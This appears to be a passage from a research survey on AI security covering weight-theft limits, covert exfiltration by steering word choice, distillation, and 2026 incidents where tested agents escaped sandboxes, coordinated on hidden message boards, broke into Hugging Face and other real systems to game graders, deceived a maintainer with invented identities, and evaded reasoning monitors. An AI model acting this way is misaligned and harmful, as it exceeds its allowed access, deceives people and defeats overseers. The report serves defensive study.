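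These rules would slow research. Engineers would have to test and sign all code before running it in an enclave, whereas researchers are used to changing an experiment and rerunning it straight away. Training one model across several sites might become impossible, because the computers need to exchange more data than the limit allows. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that sites could exchange updates once a day on physical media, but call the idea speculative. Restricting access to weights need not be as disruptive. RAND points out that many researchers can work through software that lets them use a model without copying it.

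The draft also leaves some problems unsolved. Private companies may not be able to vet employees thoroughly enough without government help, and nobody has a reliable way to screen incoming data for hidden attacks. Current AI chips lack some of the protections that SL5 needs. Adding them takes years, so the work has to start long before a developer needs SL5.

### How a limit on outbound data slows a thief

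Model weights may take up a terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) or more, so a developer can slow a theft by limiting how much data leaves the computers that hold them. The number of days a thief needs is the size of the weights divided by the amount of data the thief can send out each day.

A thief with an unrestricted connection of 10 gigabits (1.25 gigabytes) per second could copy a one-terabyte file in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. If the developer limited all outbound traffic to 1,000 gigabytes a day, because it needed only that much to send customers their answers, copying the file would take at least a day, even if the thief used the whole allowance.

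Using the whole allowance would cut customers off and attract attention. A careful thief would instead hide pieces of the weights in ordinary answers by steering the model's choice between equally suitable words, then collect the answers through fake customer accounts. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to catch this. A model uses random numbers to choose among likely words, so a separate trusted computer that knows those numbers can repeat the choice and flag answers that don't match.

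The check is imperfect because small differences in calculation sometimes change a word even when nobody has interfered. In tests on a model with 30 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), the check cut the share of traffic a thief could use to less than 0.5%. At 0.5%, a thief could take five gigabytes a day and would need 200 days to copy the file.

The thief can respond by making the file smaller. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, compressed a small model to a sixteenth of its size. Ordinary compression has to leave a model ready to run, but a thief can compress it further and repair the damage later. The team repaired their model by training it on about 0.01% as much text as it originally learned from, and its accuracy on a standard knowledge test fell by only 1.6%. They estimate that attackers could shrink some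 models by a factor of up to 100.

Delay helps only if the developer uses the time to catch the thief. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed chance *p* of detection each day, so the chance of finishing a theft that takes *T* days is (1 − *p*)^*T*. The table applies this formula to the one-terabyte file, with an invented detection rate of 1% a day.

| Situation | Data to send | Data the thief can send per day | Time needed | Chance of finishing undetected |
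|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, 10-gigabit connection | 1,000 GB | 108,000 GB | 13 minutes | Almost 100% |
| Limit of 1,000 GB a day | 1,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 1 day | 99% |
| Same limit, with answers checked | 1,000 GB | 5 GB | 200 days | 13% |
| Same, file compressed 16 times | 62.5 GB | 5 GB | 12.5 days | 88% |
| Same, file compressed 100 times | 10 GB | 5 GB | 2 days | 98% |

The figures are only a rough guide, because both teams experimented on models much smaller than the leading ones. But they do show that a limit as generous as the one in this example achieves little on its own. If a thief compressed the file to a sixteenth of its size, the developer would have to cut usable traffic to a sixteenth or catch a larger share of altered answers for the theft to still take 200 days.

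The more customers use a model, the higher its developer must set the upload limit. In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, Greenblatt (2024) imagined a future model with 100 terabytes of weights that writes a short book for every person on Earth. With extreme compression, the books would take up only a tenth as much space as the weights. An accompanying experiment achieved some of that compression but suggested that the rest would need further techniques. Greenblatt estimated a chance of about 25% that such limits could cheaply force thieves to break into the building, and later became less optimistic because developers had started to favour smaller models.

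RAND's experts debated limits on outbound data heatedly. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought they would be ineffective and would seriously harm legitimate use. In May 2025, Anthropic described its own limits as preliminary. It said that introducing them had forced it to learn how data was leaving its systems, which helped it detect other intrusions.

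Even a strict limit leaves other routes open. An intruder who can't remove the weights might secretly run the model on the developer's computers, and an employee might carry out a storage drive. Small secrets are also much harder to contain. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) describes a test that a developer can apply after every answer without accumulating false alarms. Some attacks that sent only a few hundredths of a bit per token went undetected for 250 answers. At that rate, a thief would take far too long to copy a large model but could still smuggle out a password or an API key.

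### Distillation needs no stolen weights

A competitor can gain much of a model's ability without its weights through distillation, which means asking the model many questions and training another model on the answers. In September 2026, US agencies including the NSA and the FBI warned that six China-based companies had used distillation on a large scale to extract abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

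A competitor that steals a model's weights gets an exact copy, which it can run immediately and alter to remove the developer's safeguards. Distillation produces an imitation that usually performs significantly worse, as Brown and colleagues note, and the competitor has to pay for the training. But it can collect the model's answers through customer accounts, without getting past the defences around the weights.

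Answers that include the model's reasoning are especially useful for training another model. In October 2026, Xint reported a flaw in OpenAI's compaction process, which condenses long conversations so that a model can continue them. According to *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026), the flaw let researchers move reasoning from one model to another, which could make distillation cheaper. Preventing distillation therefore requires protecting outputs, for example by limiting how many questions one customer can ask or by withholding the reasoning.

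Distillation weakens the commercial case for expensive protection of the weights of a model already on sale, since competitors have a cheaper and less risky way to catch up. It weakens the case much less for a model that the developer keeps to itself, because outsiders can't query it. Thiergart and colleagues have this second situation in mind, as they expect a developer close to automating AI research to get more value from using its best model internally than from selling access to it.

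### Rare catastrophes and ordinary breaches

People who want much stronger protection for weights argue that a theft could be disastrous and permanent. A company can't cancel a stolen model the way it can cancel a stolen key, even if the model could help build weapons or automate hacking. Much of the damage would fall on people outside the company, and Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that market forces alone won't solve the problem. On this view, the absence of a confirmed theft offers little comfort, because a single theft could cause such a disaster.

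The opposing argument is that developers should spend their next dollar on preventing ordinary breaches, which are already happening. Revoking an exposed key costs almost nothing, and LiteLLM exposed its users to malicious software by failing to revoke one. An isolated data centre would cost far more and would not have protected customers whose conversations leaked from a supplier's storage.

The disagreement depends partly on how much a security project would reduce the chance of theft, which nobody knows. Suppose a $10 million project reduces the yearly chance of a $100 billion theft by one in 10,000. It prevents $10 million of losses a year on average, so it pays for itself in the first year. If it reduces the chance by only one in a million, it prevents $100,000 a year and looks like a worse investment than a few engineers who look for exposed keys. The absence of confirmed thefts is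 compatible with either figure.

Much of the work, though, protects both weights and customer data, because a spy can use the same exposed keys and unpatched servers as a criminal. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that these basics are important, and RAND generally recommends that a developer get each level working well before paying for the next, except for measures that take years to put in place. A developer that still has keys in public code should revoke them first, but if it expects to need SL5 by 2028 or 2029, it also has to start planning the buildings and chips now.

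## What happened when models under test broke into real systems?

In 2026, models being tested on their hacking ability attacked unrelated outside systems without being asked to. The main cases came from OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

A common hacking test is the capture-the-flag exercise. The tester hides secret text, called the flag, on a target machine, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. Developers usually run these tests without the filters that stop customers from using a model for hacking, because the filters would hide what the model can do. They then rely on the sandbox to keep the model from harming anyone outside the test.

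### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In ExploitGym, the test that led to the Hugging Face breach, a model must attack a program through a particular flaw. OpenAI ran many copies of its models at once, each working as an agent in its own sandbox. The sandboxes had no direct internet connection. But agents sometimes needed to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from an internal server that ran a program called Artifactory and could reach the internet. Many of the sandboxes logged in to the server with the same credential. OpenAI's technical report contains a detailed chronology of what the agents did next and how staff responded.

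In May, agents in training runs discovered that they could leave files on the server for other agents to read, which gave them a message board that OpenAI had not intended. By 26 May, some had also reached the internet through the server. An internal team noticed both problems around that time, but the leaders who handled the security incident in July did not know about the message board.

On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator control of the server, starting from the shared credential. The next day a monitoring tool flagged a scan of the research network. Responders traced the scan to the test and found that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.

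It continued for another week, until heavy traffic from the agents crashed the server late on 4 July. Responders investigating the crash on 5 July found that agents had taken over the server and created an unauthorised account on it. The responders took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By the next day OpenAI had removed the shared credential from new work, blocked the route the agents had used and switched to a rebuilt server. Rebuilding the server wiped the message board.

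OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The rebuilt server still linked the sandboxes to the internet, and agents used it to reach an outside website just after midnight UTC on 8 July. Later that day they set up another message board, using a method that did not require the shared credential.

On 10 July an agent found 14 working credentials belonging to Hugging Face users in a public dataset. Agents used these and flaws in Hugging Face's software to enter its production systems on 11 July. In under 13 hours they went from running code in one small part of those systems to having administrator access across several groups of servers. They also copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. It later counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder.

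Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the breach had affected its data. Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents had moved on to its own research network. On 19 July an alert about unusual account activity led staff to the ExploitGym agents, and about five and a half hours later staff began shutting the test down. In that time, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from the cloud service where OpenAI kept passwords and keys for its research systems. On 20 July OpenAI found that its agents had collected credentials that Hugging Face already knew were stolen. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

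The restart on 7 July is the hardest of these decisions to defend. On 27 June, staff knew that agents were scanning the network and sending each other messages. By 5 July, they knew that agents had taken over the server between the sandboxes and the internet. They repaired the flaw they had found, which is the normal response to a break-in, but then restarted the tests with equally capable agents, which could look for another. OpenAI could have kept the tests off until the sandboxes could work without that server, and it did remove the server from the sandboxes after the breach.

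OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that some of the early signals should have prompted a faster response. Those signals are easier to recognise in hindsight, since OpenAI knew of no earlier unauthorised attack by a group of AI agents. OpenAI also blames weak escalation, which fits what happened in May, when one team saw the problem but the people who could have acted on it did not see it.

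OpenAI already had a tool that might have helped: chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a second model reads the reasoning an agent writes as it works and flags anything suspicious. OpenAI used it on many training runs and on most of its internal coding work, but not on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. The version it had at the time might have done worse, because OpenAI has revised and expanded its monitoring since the incident.

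### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the agents' messages and reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to customers.

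Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30% to 40% of the test's target programs cannot be attacked through the specified flaw. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. They had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected a grader to check how they had obtained each flag, so they spent days trying to fool that grader instead of just submitting the calculated flags. OpenAI's version of the test had no such grader, and the calculated flags would have earned full marks.

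OpenAI describes the attack on Hugging Face mainly as a search for answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were trying more to learn how the grader worked, since many were already confident that their tasks were impossible. On either account, the agents were trying to get a better score.

The agents had instructions to use only the specified flaw, and many wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. Most joined the attack anyway, including more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before it. One agent stopped because it thought it should not harm real infrastructure, then carried on after another agent posted "GO". A few refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical".

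OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could redact confidential information, though the investigators say they stand by their conclusions. They took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They had too much text to read in six days, so they delegated most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and they caught it making errors. The investigation did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, so its findings are much better evidence about the agents' behaviour than about OpenAI's security.

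### Anthropic's tests at Irregular

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to start searching its own records on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests the same day and published the results of the search a week later. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude broke into the systems of real organisations. Four of the six runs affected the same organisation, so Anthropic counted three incidents.

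All three incidents happened in test environments run by Irregular, an outside company that evaluates models for Anthropic. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open, and neither noticed for months. The two victims Anthropic had reached by the time it published had not noticed the break-ins.

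Anthropic later found a fourth incident. Its first search had relied on AI agents to find the relevant transcripts, and the agents missed some. These turned up in August while staff were assembling material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other work, and found no other case as serious. The four incidents, which occurred in seven runs, were as follows.

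- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026, after it had been unable to abandon its task. Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth.
- Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company whose name matched a real website. In four runs it attacked the real company instead. It extracted credentials, got into a database with several hundred rows of live data, and deleted some records.
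- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on the Python registry PyPI, hoping that its fictional target would install it. Fifteen real systems did so in the hour or so before PyPI removed the package. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used that company's leaked credentials to enter its database.
- An internal research model lost contact with its target because the machine was set to shut down after 24 hours. It scanned about 9,000 other addresses, broke into at least one real company's systems, and stopped when it recognised the company's name.

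Claude needed much less ingenuity than OpenAI's agents did. It left the test through a connection that was already open and got into the victims' systems with basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords. Each run involved a single agent, and Anthropic found no sign that any agent tried to hide what it had done.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. We can't infer much from this rate about how often Claude misbehaves when it has the chance, because many of those runs may never have had a working connection or any reason to use one.

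### The AI Security Institute's tests

AISI found a similar problem on 28 July, when its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff traced the traffic to an agent that had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of seven models on a hacking exercise. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

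In the most serious case, an agent researched the people who maintained the open-source project and invented several identities to press one of them to accept its code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. Another agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and reused the accounts it left behind. AISI found no resulting harm in the real world, but said that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

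AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and the test would resemble a real attack. No agent escaped from the sandbox. Nobody had told the agents not to use their internet access against real people, because AISI had not thought models with safety training needed that instruction. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this kind of conduct "genie behavior", a fitting name for a system that does what somebody asked in a way they never wanted.

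### Leaked keys outside hacking tests

Models have also misused real systems outside hacking tests. *OpenAI Says Its Models Searched GitHub for Leaked API Keys During Training* (Kovacs, 2026) covers six reports of misbehaviour by OpenAI's models, which the company published in September. The models had used leaked API keys, uploaded data where the public could see it, and bypassed limits on network access. Wiz's researchers had searched GitHub for the same kind of leak when they studied the Forbes AI 50. An AI model that is stuck on a training exercise, as well as a criminal, can now use a key left in public code to get into a system.

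OpenAI's technical report describes two cases from May, before the July break-in at Hugging Face. On 13 May an agent in a training run could not find a file it needed, so it used a Hugging Face user's exposed token to look for the file on Hugging Face. On 26 May other agents found six exposed tokens and used them to create a repository on Hugging Face. One agent then built a small relay there that let it send requests to other websites. OpenAI has no evidence that the activity on 26 May was connected to the break-in.

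In both cases, an exposed token let the agents act as its owner, so they did not have to hack Hugging Face. OpenAI had given the first agent's training run internet access, so that agent had not escaped from anything.

### Did the sandbox fail, or the model?

Anthropic has changed its mind about the cause. In July, it described its three incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", a harness being the software that connects a model to its tools and task. On this account, Claude had done what the exercise required, and had taken everything it could reach to be part of a simulation because the prompt described it that way. Anthropic was also reassured that the research model, its newest, had stopped on its own once it recognised that a company was real.

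At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed "a failure of operational security, as well as two alignment issues". One alignment issue was motivated reasoning, meaning Claude interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. In a later assessment, Anthropic said it should not have based such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on what Claude had written.

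The experiments behind that assessment are fairly persuasive. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs that the model had received during its run, one at a time. The copies judged that 79% of them came from real systems. During the original run, Mythos 5 had clearly acknowledged such evidence in only about 1% of its steps. The model was evidently able to recognise the real internet but rarely did so during the attack.

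Anthropic also restarted the run from points just before the harmful steps and added signs that the internet was real. With stronger signs, Mythos 5 wrote more often that it might affect real people, but it went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned its original plan in every rerun only when a line of output explicitly stated that it had reached a live machine on the public internet. In 22% of those reruns, it still looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

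The research model's decision to stop also looks less reassuring than it did in July. When Anthropic reran the last part of that test, the model backed off within ten steps only 5.5% of the time. Anthropic acknowledges that the reruns may understate how often the model would stop, because each began partway through an attack and a model that has already started may be more likely to continue. Even so, the original run is little evidence that newer models can be relied on to stop.

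OpenAI blamed both security and alignment from the start, and its technical report covers the lessons for each in separate chapters. On security, OpenAI concluded that a sandbox needs several independent barriers, so that one undiscovered flaw can't open a path to the internet. On alignment, it traced the agents' behaviour partly to training. Its models had sometimes earned rewards by tampering with the computers they were working on, and this kind of probing became more common over one of the training runs that produced the research model.

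Others focused mostly on security. In *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Axios presented the disclosures as raising questions about how laboratories secure their test environments, and Thallam blamed faulty environments outright.

One way to test these explanations is to change one thing at a time. The table below gives judgements, based on the published accounts, of whether each incident would still have happened under each of two changes. The first is a sealed sandbox, with no direct or indirect route to the internet. The second is a better-behaved model in the original sandbox, which would keep to its task, take seriously any signs that a target is real, and stop if it couldn't finish legitimately.

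| Incident | Would a sealed sandbox alone have prevented it? | Would a better-behaved model alone have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Yes, provided that the software server had no internet connection either | Yes. The instructions limited agents to one flaw, and many recognised that the attack was out of scope |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and the company with the same name | Yes | Probably, but the prompt and the matching name could have misled even a careful model at first |
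| Claude Mythos 5 and the PyPI package | Yes | Yes. Its own reasoning noted that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong |
| Anthropic's research model | Yes | Probably. Most of the evidence it gathered showed that the internet was real |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | Unclear until Anthropic has studied the case |
| AISI's exercise | Yes, but AISI had opened the connection on purpose | Yes. The exercise did not require deceiving real people |
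| OpenAI's agents and the exposed tokens in May | Yes, but OpenAI had given at least one of the runs internet access on purpose | Yes. A careful model would not use a stranger's token |

In most rows, either change would have been enough to prevent the incident. Anthropic was therefore right in July that a sealed environment would have prevented its incidents, and it still says so. But it was wrong to treat this as a reason to think the model's behaviour mattered less, because a model is still responsible for a break-in that better security would have stopped.

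The two remedies differ in how reliable they are. At Irregular, somebody could have found the open connection before the test by trying to load a web page. A sealed sandbox also works however the model behaves. OpenAI's case is harder because OpenAI had tested its sandbox and believed it was sealed, but the agents got out through flaws that nobody knew about. As models get better at finding such flaws, they may escape sandboxes that contained earlier models.

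Improving a model's behaviour makes attacks less likely but doesn't rule them out. OpenAI found after the incident that the software and instructions it uses in ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. If that reduction had applied to the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, about seven would still have attacked. A single agent found the first working credentials and, a day later, the first way into Hugging Face's servers, and the others copied it. The calculation is crude, because agents encouraged one another and seven might never have formed a group. Still, a developer that runs tens of thousands of agents can't rely on every one of them behaving well.

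Anthropic's newer models show the same limit. In a simulated version of the PyPI exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. That is a large improvement, but still far too often to leave the connection open. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly in this case, that their environment was simulated.

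The design of the tests, which neither explanation covers, contributed to nearly all of these incidents. OpenAI's agents had impossible tasks. The research model at Irregular was searching for a machine that no longer existed. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the exercise, although AISI notes that agents also misbehaved in runs without this fault. A person in that position would normally tell the organisers that the exercise was broken, but the agents often had no way to do so.

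Telling a model that it may end a broken task can make a large difference. Anthropic reran the research model's test with an instruction that it could do so without penalty if it explained why. When the reruns started from the point where the model's target disappeared, it gave up within four steps every time. When they started later, with the model already reasoning about whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten steps only 40% of the time.

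Timing also mattered for Mythos 5. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time if it had just read the reminder, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more steps since.

Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to confirm that each challenge is solvable, check the sandbox before every evaluation, and watch runs live. It also wants them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as facts, such as "You do not have internet access". If somebody has left a connection open, the instruction is still clear, but the factual statement is false and gives the model a reason to think that whatever it reaches must be fake.

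Anthropic tried a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event, but it missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model's reasoning repeatedly included the claim that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated that claim as true too. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught this behaviour.

These failures also differ from the breaches in earlier sections because the sandbox was meant to contain a model, while most security work is meant to keep intruders out. Anthropic says its tests ran on separate machines with no access to its sensitive systems or customer data, so the victims were outsiders. It had spent the spring strengthening its defences, and had moved engineers from other work to help, but it acknowledges that this effort did not cover evaluations, especially those run by other companies. At OpenAI both kinds of protection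 failed, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face's servers also took over some of OpenAI's own.

A company can run a hacking test in a sandbox sealed off from the internet, but it can't do the same with an agent whose job is to answer email or fill in forms on websites. Developers can add other protections to such agents, and both OpenAI and Anthropic say that the filters on their public products would have blocked or flagged much of what happened in these tests. But Anthropic found that the classifiers that block dangerous actions in products like Claude Code would have stopped only two of its three main incidents.

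## Do outside evaluators give attackers new ways in?

The open connection at Irregular let a model escape its test, but third-party evaluators also have to guard against intruders. They test developers' models, often before release and sometimes with the safeguards switched off, so they hold material that ordinary customers never receive. METR sorts its data into four categories by sensitivity.

| Category | What METR holds |
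|---|---|
| Published | Results and transcripts that anyone can read |
| Generic model access | Unpublished results about public models, and API keys for those models |
| Sensitive model access | Outputs from private models, hidden reasoning, and keys to unreleased models or models without their usual safeguards |
| Highly sensitive information | Details of a model's design and training, release dates, and incidents inside a developer |

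A key to a model without safeguards is worth more to a criminal than an ordinary customer's key, because that model will carry out requests the public version refuses. Hidden reasoning would help a competitor distill the model. METR keeps the two most sensitive categories behind internal barriers and lets researchers work more freely with the rest. Two incidents in 2026 tested that division.

### Three weeks on a stolen key

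In March 2026, a METR researcher was running AI agents from a dashboard on a personal cloud server. The researcher had made the dashboard accessible over the internet behind a Google login. But the app was "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI model had written it from the researcher's instructions, and a flaw silently switched the login off, so anyone could open the dashboard for several days. The server also held a key to METR's general account for public models.

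METR suspects that the attacker found the dashboard by searching lists of new websites for names connected with AI agents. The attacker told one of the agents to reveal its API key, then added a separate login to the server as a way back in. Over three weeks, the attacker stole about $600,000 in model credits.

Any company could have lost a key this way, but the theft lasted so long partly because of the work METR does. Large evaluations use enormous amounts of text, and tests of unreleased models produce so many spurious errors about usage limits that staff had grown used to them. METR's internal usage display also didn't show every user when requests were hitting those limits. The developer had given METR the credits for free, so there was no bill to alert staff, and METR couldn't set a spending limit on the key.

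METR's internal barriers worked in this case. The researcher had no access to unreleased models or confidential information, so the attacker got only a key to models that any customer can pay to use. METR and its security consultant, Calif, found no sign that the attacker got any further. METR lost free credits rather than cash, and the developer paid to run the models.

### A flawed database during an attack

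In early May, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it. They seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to the most advanced models. They used AI agents to search METR's public systems for flaws, tried passwords stolen from elsewhere, and sent staff fraudulent messages. METR shut down nearly all its public services and cut off its staff's access to sensitive data while it worked out how far the attack had gone.

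Around the same time, METR made a mistake that could have helped the hackers. Its public website for reading test transcripts accepted queries to the database behind it. The queries were supposed to return only public records, but a bug also made unpublished results accessible. Those results should have concerned only public models, but staff had accidentally put some sensitive outputs in the same database.

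The hackers probed this query service in passing. METR found no evidence that they discovered the bug or read anything private. To reach the sensitive transcripts, they would have had to exploit the bug, find the right records and download them without triggering an error message, which METR considers highly unlikely.

METR took the service offline early in its response to the attack, then put it back online a few days later without noticing the bug, even though it was on high alert. An independent security researcher eventually found the flaw and reported it, and METR paid a reward. METR was partly lucky that the hackers did not return to the service after it was restored.

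METR has since hired a security lead and moved its public applications to an environment separate from its internal systems, so a similar mistake should no longer expose private data. Researchers now need a security review before they put an application on the internet. METR also monitors keys for unusual use, has added spending alerts where it can, and has made its credentials expire sooner.

### Evaluation software that stores keys

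Many companies test their own AI products with software they buy, which creates a similar risk on a smaller scale. One example is Comet's Opik, which uses a second model to grade the first model's answers. Opik stores the API key it uses to call the grading model.

Between 24 and 26 October 2026, an intruder used a key from an inactive account to enter some of Comet's internal test workspaces. The account had no administrator rights, but the intruder still took 29 of Comet's own keys for OpenAI and Anthropic models. Comet disclosed the breach in a post by Nimrod Lahav, which *Your AI Evaluator Holds Keys Worth Stealing* (Brinsa, 2026) compares with changes to Opik's code.

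Comet has not explained exactly how the intruder extracted the keys, but its fix suggests a method. Opik hid saved keys from view but sent each one to the model provider's address listed in the settings. Someone with permission to edit the settings could have replaced that address with their own server's and received the key. Opik now requires users to re-enter the key when they change the address.

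An AI provider noticed unusual activity and alerted Comet. Comet says its access logs show that the intruder did not touch customers' data, accounts or keys. Brinsa, who advises companies on AI risk, points out that the free version of Opik has its login switched off by default. Anyone who can reach an installation without a login can edit its settings, so its owner has to control who can get onto the network.

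In May 2026, attackers broke into an Amazon cloud account belonging to Braintrust, another evaluation platform, and probably gained access to the keys its customers use for AI models. According to SecurityWeek, Braintrust said that the breach had affected at least one customer and that three others had reported suspicious jumps in their use of AI models.

Neither case involved unreleased models, so we can learn little from them about the risk of letting outsiders test such models. Gateways such as LiteLLM have the same weakness, so it is not unique to evaluation. But a company that buys a tool to check its AI has to trust one more supplier to protect a key.

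### Why evaluators ask for deeper access

Developers could reduce these risks by giving evaluators less access, but this would weaken the tests. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. It defines three levels of access, based mainly on the first two parts.

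| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Send prompts and read the outputs | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2, grey-box | Also see some internal values, such as the probability of each word | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3, white-box | Inspect all the model's internal workings and retrain it | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

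An evaluator who moves from AL1 to AL2 can see word probabilities, which make rare answers easier to measure. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in every 1,000 attempts, which matters if millions of people will use the model. An evaluator who can only read outputs and asks 100 times has about a 10% chance of seeing that answer, because the chance of missing it every time is 0.999^100, or about 90%. An evaluator who can see the probabilities can calculate the chance of that answer directly.

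The same probabilities can help a competitor work out a model's size and parts of its design, as researchers have done. Other kinds of deeper access involve a similar trade-off. Retraining a model can reveal abilities that its safeguards hide, but an attacker who takes over the evaluator's account could then use those abilities. Evaluators who work for several developers may also accidentally carry knowledge from one to another.

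AISI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. With more time, evaluators can design tests for the particular model and repeat any that go wrong. But a longer evaluation also gives a thief more time to use a stolen login.

Developers can reduce the danger while still giving evaluators access. Charnock and colleagues recommend accounts that expire automatically, logs of everything evaluators do, and interfaces that let evaluators study a model's internal workings without receiving its weights. With such an interface, developers don't have to hand over a copy that could leak, as LLaMA did.

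Charnock and colleagues think these measures can probably manage the risks, but they base this largely on practice in other industries. Some of the more advanced tools are not ready for routine use. Secure enclaves, which let outsiders run approved analyses on protected data, still require everyone involved to be online at once, and other privacy tools handle very large computations poorly. METR's experience also suggests that barriers depend on staff's daily habits. Dividing its data limited the theft in March, but in May sensitive outputs were in the wrong database.

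### RUSI's map of access and threats

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sets out a way to decide which protections each kind of access needs. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published it in May 2026, drawing on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all. Google, which decides how much access outsiders get to its own AI models, supported the project.

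The framework rates how much each kind of access would help an attacker carry out each kind of attack. A high rating means the attack would be significantly harder without that access. The table lists only the high ratings.

| What the evaluator can reach | Threats with a high rating |
|---|---|
| The model's answers | Bypassing its safeguards |
| Its internal workings, to read | Theft of the model; accidental exposure |
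| Its internal workings, to change | Tampering; bypassing safeguards; use of the model to cause harm; access that continues after the evaluation |
| Its settings | None |
| Training data | Reconstructing the model's abilities; accidental exposure |
| Evaluation data and results | Accidental exposure |
| Connected tools and systems | Access that continues after the evaluation |
| The computers that run it | Stolen credentials; access that continues after the evaluation |

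Permission to change a model's internal workings carries the most risk overall, because an attacker could plant a hidden behaviour that affects everyone who later uses the model. Access to the model's answers or to evaluation results carries the least, though neither is harmless. For example, an attacker could use a list of the weaknesses testers found to decide where to start.

These ratings do not measure how often attacks happen. Theft of credentials for querying a model gets only a medium rating, yet attackers stole such credentials from METR in March and from Comet in October. Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative and want developers and evaluators to refine them with data from real incidents. For now, an evaluator with a small budget might do better to start by protecting its credentials than by addressing the highest-rated threats.

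Many of the proposed remedies are standard security practice. Hurel and colleagues recommend physical security keys for logging in, credentials that expire automatically, and accounts limited to what each test requires. They say developers should assess an evaluator's security before granting access and agree with the evaluator on how quickly to report a breach. They also recommend searching for dormant accounts, which might have found the one at Comet before the intruder used it.

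The framework makes developers responsible for all the technical controls, and makes developers and evaluators jointly responsible for nearly all the other measures. It assigns no measure to evaluators alone. That makes sense for an interface the developer runs, but the developer could not have inspected a METR researcher's personal server. The framework also focuses on human attackers and human mistakes, so it offers little guidance on containing a model that attacks other systems during a test.

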